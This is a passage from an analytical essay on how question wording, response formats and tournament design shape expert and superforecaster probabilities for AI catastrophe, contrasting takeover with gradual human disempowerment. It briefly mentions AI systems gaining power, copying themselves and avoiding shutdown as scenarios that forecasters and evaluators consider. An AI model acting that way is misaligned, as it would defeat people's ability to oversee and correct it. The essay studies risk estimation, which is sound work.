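The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. Among people asked the broad question, 47% gave an answer of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked about control. Because people favour round numbers, this difference of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

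People took the extra words into account. Adding a 100-year time limit lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it logically should, although a gap that small could be chance. Naming a cause raised the mean, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman added the invasion of Poland to their question about diplomatic relations.

The difference may have a more innocent explanation. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, each respondent saw only one version, so the question about control may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, and the 16.2% may be the figure that is wrong. Some respondents may have made the slip Tversky and Kahneman suspected, and estimated how likely catastrophe would be if people couldn't control advanced AI. Others may have hesitated to blame "AI advances" for a disaster they would put down to human failings, whereas the phrase "human inability" let them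 blame people. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The effect is modest in relative terms. Naming the cause multiplied the mean estimate by 1.2, whereas adding causes in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments multiplied estimates by 1.4 to 3.4. But 1.2 is a minimum, because the right answer to the question about control was probably below 16.2%. If respondents thought that a quarter of the danger came from other causes, for example, the right answer would have been about 12%, and their mean estimate was 1.6 times that.

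This is the best evidence so far for the inflation claim, since it comes from AI researchers and concerns the outcome in dispute. It shows that naming a cause can raise an estimate. It doesn't show that a clear scenario raises estimates more than a diffuse risk does, because nobody received a version that named a gradual cause, such as "economic competition between companies that use AI". The phrase "inability to control" doesn't describe a specific scenario either, so some respondents may have pictured a hostile machine and others a society that gradually lost control.

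### Other wordings, larger effects

Nearly all respondents also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed it would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% and a median of 5%.

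The mean answer was 9%, about seven points below the earlier 16.2%, even though this question takes the arrival of very powerful machines for granted and covers anything as bad as extinction, which should both raise the estimate. The gap is more than twice as large as the effect of naming a cause. One possible explanation, from support theory, is that the form named good outcomes as well as bad ones, which led people to give the good ones more weight. Another is that some respondents saw permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", especially if they imagined people living comfortably under it. If so, the 9% leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

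The largest effect in the survey concerns timing. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly framing affects expert surveys. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. If so, concrete detail made a future less believable, much as students who tried to picture an illness with vague symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it.

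### Which scenarios worry researchers

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next were manipulation of public opinion (79%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), and worsening inequality (71%).

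The version that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a journal in October 2025 gives the full list, ordered from most to least extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong comes seventh. Two of the last three scenarios involve near-full automation. In one, most people become economically powerless, and in the other they struggle to find meaning in life. Between these two is a scenario in which AI with the wrong goals becomes very powerful and reduces people's role in making decisions.

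Researchers evidently don't overlook harms merely because they are slow and have many causes. They ranked three such harms, false information, manipulation and inequality, above a catastrophe with a clear cause. But the slow harms at the top of the list were already visible in 2023, whereas those at the bottom, from which gradual disempowerment would develop, were still speculative. This fits the availability heuristic well, though it also fits a sensible decision to worry first about what is already happening.

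The wording may have pushed the automation scenarios down too. About 47% of respondents thought economic powerlessness deserved serious concern, while 68% of American voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll regarded AI's effect on unemployment as an important concern. Grace and colleagues suggest that people consider more extreme scenarios less likely, and "economically powerless" is more extreme than losing a job. They also warn that a high rating could mean respondents thought a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, so the ranking cannot be converted into probabilities.

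Respondents could add a scenario of their own under "other", but the great majority did not, as one might expect from the experiments with the car that won't start. Of the 115 who did, 75% rated their scenario a substantial or extreme concern.

In a separate question, respondents judged how likely the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven possible traits. The median respondent rated only one, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. Carlsmith's whole chain depends on that trait. If a familiar story about machines seizing power had influenced these researchers, most of them still didn't accept its central premise.

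### Six boxes for one catastrophe

Specialists in AI safety and governance gave a rather different picture in August 2020. The organisers of an online survey approached 135 of them, mostly at leading research organisations, and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of these had happened:

- a single hostile AI system quickly became able to dominate the world;
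- many AI systems that had learned to seek influence failed catastrophically together;
- AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lost some of their influence over the future;
- developments in AI made a human war worse;
- somebody misused AI deliberately;
- something else happened.

The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The scenario about easily measured goals is the closest to a diffuse risk, and its median was about the same as that of the scenario about a single dominant system.

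The means for the named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six boxes would give. Drift towards equal shares could produce such similar means, but individual answers were far from equal. Of the respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three of the boxes, and every box received 70% or more from at least one person. On average, answers lay between 9 and 18 points from the mean, depending on the box. The organisers calculated that this distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. So the averages are similar partly because strong opinions cancelled out. Drift may still have moved each person's answers somewhat closer to an equal split, but the survey had no box for an implausible risk that could show by how much.

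Even with that doubt, the result supports the omission claim. The median respondent assigned a total of 50% of the risk to the three scenarios with misaligned AI, leaving half for war, misuse and unnamed causes. Published estimates look much more lopsided, with seven of the fifteen collected earlier covering only takeover or misalignment. Specialists seem to worry about a wider range of risks than their published estimates suggest, at least when a survey includes options for them.

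About 69% of respondents had also lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, a single dominant system, since they began working on AI safety or governance. Some may have done so only because other disasters came to seem likelier to happen first. The organisers pointed out that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although its estimated probability was similar. Most of the scenarios that people described under "other" had no public write-up. The survey is better evidence for the attention claim than a comparison of budgets, because the same people did the research and judged the risks. It isn't conclusive, since researchers may have found the single system easier to study, and the median respondent rated their confidence in these answers at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

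### One worst worry

All these respondents chose from dangers that somebody else had listed. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260 responses for analysis. The open question drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

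Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

The result is compatible with a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, because the share of people who rank a danger first is a different quantity from the probability they give it. If every AI researcher put extinction at 5% and felt certain that misinformation would get worse, they could all name misinformation as their main concern without contradicting themselves.

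But someone who really believed in a 5% chance of human extinction might be expected to worry about it more than about almost anything else, because the loss would be so large. The low share suggests that many researchers either don't weigh dangers by their size or had never considered the 5% until they filled in the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

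Gradual disempowerment comes up even less often in the open answers. Only 1.0% fall into a category for loss of human agency or meaning through automation, less than a third of the share for existential risk. People name its components separately much more often. Besides jobs, 3.9% of answers concerned the concentration of power, 3.8% inequality, 2.3% the loss of skills and 2.1% the conduct of big technology companies. If none of these categories overlapped, they would add up to about 20% of answers together with jobs and disempowerment, compared with a corresponding total of 11% for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears. The sums depend on how one groups the categories, and most people who named jobs were surely not thinking of the end of human influence. Still, they show that the parts of a diffuse risk can be common worries while hardly anybody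 mentions the whole.

Answers also varied with beliefs about AGI. Among researchers who considered it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their worst worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. Asking for a single worst worry therefore partly measures what future a person expects.

### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

All the estimates so far have been percentages, and that format may affect the answers more than anything in the wording of the questions. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, participants first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. They then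 gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the new answer was lower by a factor of 750,000. The form of the answer and the examples beside it had both changed, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. People asked for a percentage may think mainly of whole numbers from 1 to 99, while reading about lightning and presidents may make odds of one in several million seem normal. It isn't clear that either answer reflects people's considered judgement.

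The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes stayed roughly constant, at 40% with percentages and 50% with the new format. A ratio of medians is a crude measure, but the answers suggest that people can have a fairly steady sense of how much of a danger comes from one source while having hardly any sense of its absolute size. The steady ratio is mildly encouraging for the question of whether takeover gets too large a share of the total, but the poor sense of absolute size makes comparisons between surveys with different formats nearly worthless.

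AI researchers may be less suggestible than the public. Grace and colleagues expect that expertise and training with numbers would dampen the effect. They also report that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures for extremely bad outcomes, whereas one would expect lower figures if familiarity with unlikely events brought estimates down. In the FAQ, AI Impacts adds that someone whose real guess was one in a million and who felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which seem unlikely to be confused attempts to express a tiny chance. These replies are reasonable, but they would carry more weight if a random half of the AI researchers had been asked the 1-in-X question, as Grace and colleagues did with their other wordings.

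### Who answers, and whether they should

O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to asking researchers for such probabilities. They argue that Grace's survey treats AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, conceals their uncertainty and diversity, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation that runs it focuses on existential risk. Knowing how to build an AI system doesn't qualify anyone to predict how parliaments and labour markets will respond to it, and gradual disempowerment depends heavily on those responses. Grace and colleagues largely accept the point about expertise. They describe their respondents as experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and say the figures shouldn't be taken as a reliable guide to the truth.

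In the FAQ, Grace still defends asking for guesses. People often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and the answers show that some were. Grace also argues that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide to hurry or regulate a technology, so it is better to state those guesses openly.

Grace spends more of the FAQ on whether worried people were more likely to respond. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in 2023. But the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most persuasive evidence against this bias is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among people who had previously given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI.

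The FAQ also compares this record with an earlier report of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, and gives that survey's response rate as 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4%) were included in the analysis, so both figures are arithmetically correct. Both are lower than the response rate in Grace's survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people with an interest in such questions were probably overrepresented.

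Grace's defence shows that the 5% median is typical of AI researchers, but not that they have good reasons for it. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as the whole group, the answer may reflect a shared habit, such as choosing 5% to mean "unlikely but I wouldn't rule it out".

### One number for two outcomes

For anyone interested in diffuse risks, the biggest drawback of Grace's question is that it asks for a single probability covering both extinction and permanent and severe disempowerment. This definition is better than one based on deaths because a respondent worried about a slow loss of influence could count it. But Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability goes to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and "extinction" may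 bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

People who repeat the figure tend to drop the second half of the outcome, disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as "extinction risk within 100 years", then lists Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future alongside other people's estimates. Grace and colleagues had encouraged the first of these errors by putting the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" As a result, answers from respondents who had gradual disempowerment in mind are treated as evidence about extinction.

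Other researchers have kept the merged outcome in new surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University whose organisers adapted the broad question for the audience. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%, compared with Grace's mean of 16.2% and median of 5%. The organisers attribute the gap to several differences. Their audience had chosen to attend, they had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the meantime. Although the two questions used nearly the same words, the roughly tenfold gap between the medians doesn't by itself show that opinion shifted that much.

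In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead or shape work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their comments show that they weren't all estimating the same thing. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it, even without any of today's humans. A third found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

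These comments suggest that disempowerment accounts for most of some leading specialists' probability estimates. The survey doesn't show how much of that disempowerment they expected to come gradually rather than through a sudden takeover, which could happen in a week.

The same respondents said whether the field should put more or fewer resources into various dangers. Support was strongest for more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted this work expanded. It scored +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), while takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. This suggests the field's attention isn't fixed on AI takeover, although the danger with the most support is still a fairly well-defined scenario.

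Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook. Attendees could also read memos in which prominent members of that community argued for giving more priority to the risk of humans seizing power, and the survey's results then appeared as the view of the field's leaders. One organiser replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Critics also complained that several schools of thought, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, might have had few of their strongest advocates among the attendees.

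The scores are also ambiguous for a simpler reason. One commenter suggested that some attendees wanted the whole field to grow and so voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another. Under a fixed budget, a score of −0.14 for misaligned takeover could come from people who thought the danger was very serious but already well funded.

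## Forecasting tournaments and panels: what can be scored

Grace and colleagues paid people for taking part in their survey, regardless of the quality of their answers. Organisers of forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, so they need questions that can be scored. Each question names an event and a date. Resolution criteria determine whether the event has happened, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into points.

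### Building a question

Resolution criteria can exclude events that most people would think a question covers. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs many of these exercises, asked a panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models and the criteria required a restriction on the initial release.

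A common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the true probability is q expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q, so honesty is the best strategy.

The Brier score does little to separate good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster puts human extinction at 0.38% and another at 3%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the scores differ by about 0.0009. Forecasts of 60% and 70% for an event that happens differ by 0.07, about 80 times as much.

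Deaths make good resolution criteria. Governments already count them, people rarely dispute what a death is, and a toll in the hundreds of millions would be hard to miss. The main dispute would be over whether AI was the cause. Human influence has no comparable unit. To ask about gradual disempowerment, an organiser would have to choose a measure of influence, a threshold and a source of data. Forecasters would then be predicting that measure, even if it didn't track the loss of influence that worried them.

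Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle, and by then it may be too late to act. Questions that settle quickly are easy to score, but the answers may have little bearing on the long run. The paper proposes asking both types of question so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of the other.

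They think slow change can be forecast too. One of their examples is a "4th Industrial Revolution", in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. No single event would mark its arrival, so they suggest forecasting a cluster of early warning signs that can be checked much sooner. In a good cluster, the signs correlate strongly with the eventual outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. The method's weakness is that choosing the signs depends on the hunches of informed observers.

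Another of their tools, the *conditional tree*, suits crisp scenarios much better. It breaks a final outcome, such as nuclear war, into a sequence of earlier events that might lead to it. Forecasters estimate the probability of the outcome X if an earlier event A happens and if it doesn't, and Karger and colleagues rate A by its evidence ratio. Leaving out a small constant, this is

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| ÷ average spread of forecasters' estimates.

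For AI catastrophe, the question of whether AI becomes strong at software engineering might have a high ratio, while the question of whether the Red Sox win the World Series has a ratio near zero. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on AI risk in *Conditional Trees*.

Suppose that one dramatic warning event would shift forecasters' estimates of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while ten small economic changes would shift them by one point each. If the spread is 5 points in every case, the ratio is 2 for the warning event and 0.2 for each economic change. An organiser who picked questions by this measure would keep the warning event and drop all ten changes, although the changes together might matter just as much. Karger and colleagues want trees that cover every important pathway but have few branches, and they admit that these aims are hard to combine.

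### Scoring before the truth arrives

For questions that won't settle for decades, Karger and colleagues recommend *reciprocal scoring*. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can find out within days how close they came, even if the question is about a pandemic 25 years away.

The idea behind reciprocal scoring goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest that readers win by choosing the faces other readers will choose. Such a contest can be won in many ways, including collusion and lazy guessing, so organisers of reciprocal scoring have to make those strategies impractical. If the teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to study the question carefully, then the best way to predict the other team's answer is to work out the right answer. Karger and several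 colleagues found in 2021 that forecasts made this way were often as accurate as those made in the usual way, though they could check this only on questions that had already been settled.

This method can score forecasts without an observable outcome. Karger and colleagues propose using it even for questions that no one could ever settle, such as which explanation of a forecast is the most insightful. An organiser could therefore use it to score forecasts of gradual disempowerment. But it rewards forecasters for agreeing with other careful people, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. If both teams have heard far more about takeover than about any slower route, each can do well by assuming that the other is thinking of takeover, and both would be rewarded for the bias that the tournament was supposed to correct.

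### The 2022 tournament

The institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

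The tournament's long-range questions about catastrophe covered only extinction and mass death. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the team split existential catastrophe into these two types. Neither includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose their influence. When a reader asked why the organisers had made this choice, one of the people who wrote up the results guessed that these outcomes were easier to define, but that person hadn't been involved in setting the questions.

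The guess is plausible, but the need for a score can't be the whole explanation. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for every forecast beyond 2030, so they never expected to base payments on whether humanity survived to 2100. They could have used the same method for a question about permanent loss of control, which another reader asked them to add. Counting deaths did ensure that everyone was estimating the same thing.

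The table gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100. In this tournament, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000.

| Cause | Over 10% of people die within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
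| Any cause, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Nuclear weapons are rated nearly twice as dangerous as AI in the first column, but AI is rated about five times as dangerous in the second. The order depends on the death toll, so a third column for permanent loss of influence might have changed it again.

Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1%, but their estimates for the named causes add up to less than half of that. They may have attributed the rest to causes that had no question of their own. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* lists AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons as the human-caused risks in the tournament, so forecasters could have had others in mind.

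However, the median forecasts for separate causes don't necessarily add up to the median forecast for total risk. Suppose three forecasters each put total extinction risk at 1%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to pathogens. The median for each cause is 0%, so the medians add up to 0%, even though nobody has left any risk for unnamed causes. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster instead gives 1% to two of the three causes, and no two choose the same pair, the median for each cause is 1%. The medians then add up to 3%, although every forecaster's total is 2%.

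This problem shrinks when the same people give high estimates for everything, since medians add exactly if forecasters rank in the same order on every cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that estimates were highly correlated across topics. So some of the missing half is probably real, though 1% is also a convenient round number for a small total. The pathogen figures are too small to affect the sum much. They come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers' funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

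Even a real gap wouldn't show that superforecasters were worried about gradual disempowerment, because the question about any cause is still about extinction.

The teams' arguments for low estimates also depend on the definition. They wrote that killing everybody would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down the millions who live in remote places. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will fall below 5,000, but they have no bearing on whether the survivors would still govern themselves. The teams did discuss one step of the gradual route, whether people would give AI control of critical systems. Some thought people would find it too risky, and others thought people would do it for the sake of efficiency. But they treated this as a step towards mass death, not as a possible catastrophe in its own right.

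### What the scores can tell us so far

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. If skill at predicting other forecasters carries over to predicting events, these lower figures deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better because they predicted one another better, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's opinions.

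Real outcomes offer a better test. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This record gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

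Both groups underestimated some AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The risk estimates depend heavily on the speed of progress. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. The forecasts ended a month before ChatGPT launched, so the 0.38% is best read as a record of opinion in 2022.

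The experts weren't a neutral sample either, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on existential risk.

### Sceptics, worriers and a thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out why the groups were so far apart. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and tried to summarise one another's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

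The participants' estimates changed little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4, not to the discussions.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. The definition is exact, but nobody could confirm a collapse under it for a million years. It also excludes every future in which AI runs a rich economy and most people are still alive. One worried participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe after moving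 some of the probability to takeover, so the definition could exclude even a scenario as clear as takeover.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
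|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The last row differs from the first in both outcome and period, so it does not by itself show that sceptics take a broad range of AI harms nearly as seriously as worriers do. The middle row helps to separate the two changes because it covers a broader outcome than the first by the same date. Counting mass deaths short of extinction raised the sceptics' estimate about eightfold, but only to 1%, which was still 31 points below the worried group's.

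The timing of the danger provides another clue. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the worried group concentrated its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If the sceptics had spread their 30% perfectly evenly, the share before 2100 would be

30% × 77/1,000 ≈ 2.3%.

On that assumption, the wider set of outcomes raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 2.3%, and the longer period raises it from 2.3% to 30%. Each change multiplies the estimate by more than ten, but nearly all of the extra percentage points come from the longer period. The worried group, by contrast, already gave 32% for mass death alone by 2100, so the other nine centuries probably account for little of its 40%.

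The follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament suggests the same. Both groups estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% for 2100 to 3% for 2200, while the AI experts' rose only from 6% to 7%.

So the sceptics mostly expect trouble later, and their 30% is weak evidence that a wider definition alone would close the gap in the forecasts for this century. The wider definition also covers only part of gradual disempowerment. It includes very low well-being, which could build up slowly without mass deaths, but it would exclude people who had lost all influence yet lived comfortably, because they would rate their lives well.

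Another question in the study comes closer to the loss of influence. Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not everyone would consider this displacement a bad outcome. The median sceptic expected humans to lose their leading role eventually, but their estimate of about one in 800 for existential catastrophe this century does not reflect that expectation, because it is based on extinction and collapse.

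The sceptics' reasons also count less against slow dangers than against fast ones. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely but is quite compatible with gradual disempowerment. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the worried group was more willing to rely on. Carlsmith's chain of premises is an argument of that sort, so a detailed causal story doesn't automatically impress people with good forecasting records. This is some evidence against the inflation claim, although Rosenberg and colleagues picked the sceptics for their low estimates, so the sceptics' reactions may not be typical of superforecasters.

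The study also looked for early signs of catastrophe, and this search again favoured clearly defined scenarios. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier. Questions about the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong, which is unsurprising when the outcome is extinction or collapse. But someone worried that firms will stop needing people would look at employment and wages among the first signs.

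The institute lists as an open question how much different stories about AI going well or badly affect each group's forecasts. It suggests finding the schools of thought within each group and comparing their stories. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether the worried group's 20% comes from one vivid scenario or from many.

### A panel that asks about politics

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to forecast the effects of AI over three years. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks.

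The panel considered the same kind of catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster caused by AI, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters can evidently assign high probabilities to AI harms less severe than mass death.

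Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each expert, then took the median of those ratios to avoid the problem with adding medians. The result was about two thirds. Experts disagreed about what the ratio meant. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

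Forecasters can avoid that dispute by estimating how likely an outcome is under rapid AI progress and how likely it is otherwise, without saying what caused it. The panel did this for two slow harms. For cybercrime, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. These losses come from millions of separate frauds, with no single culprit or event, but the FBI publishes the total, so the forecasts can be checked against it.

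The panel's forecast about democracy is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries on matters such as elections, civil liberties and political participation, and places them in four groups, the lowest of which is authoritarian regimes. China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in this group to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two or more of the other eight, which include the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that three or more would. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

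This 25% is higher than the 10% for mass death, even though it applies to a deadline 60 years earlier. Authoritarian rule can end, and many countries have recovered from it, so the two figures aren't competing estimates of the same catastrophe. But the result supports the omission claim, because experts put a sizeable probability on a slow political harm once an organiser gave them a measure of it.

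Unlike a death toll, the index can register a decline that has no single cause or date, and because its publisher updates it regularly, forecasters can see the trend before 2040. But the forecast doesn't count a country that falls only as far as "hybrid regime", the group above authoritarian. It also doesn't cover countries outside the ten largest economies or show whether a fallen democracy could recover.

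The index fits dictatorship better than gradual disempowerment. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a country might hold fair elections and protect free speech while its citizens mattered less and less, because the government depended on AI companies for revenue and AI systems for advice. The people who score countries might notice if elected politicians no longer decided policy, but they would be less likely to notice a loss of influence over the economy or culture, which lie largely outside the index.

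### Votes that looked like probabilities

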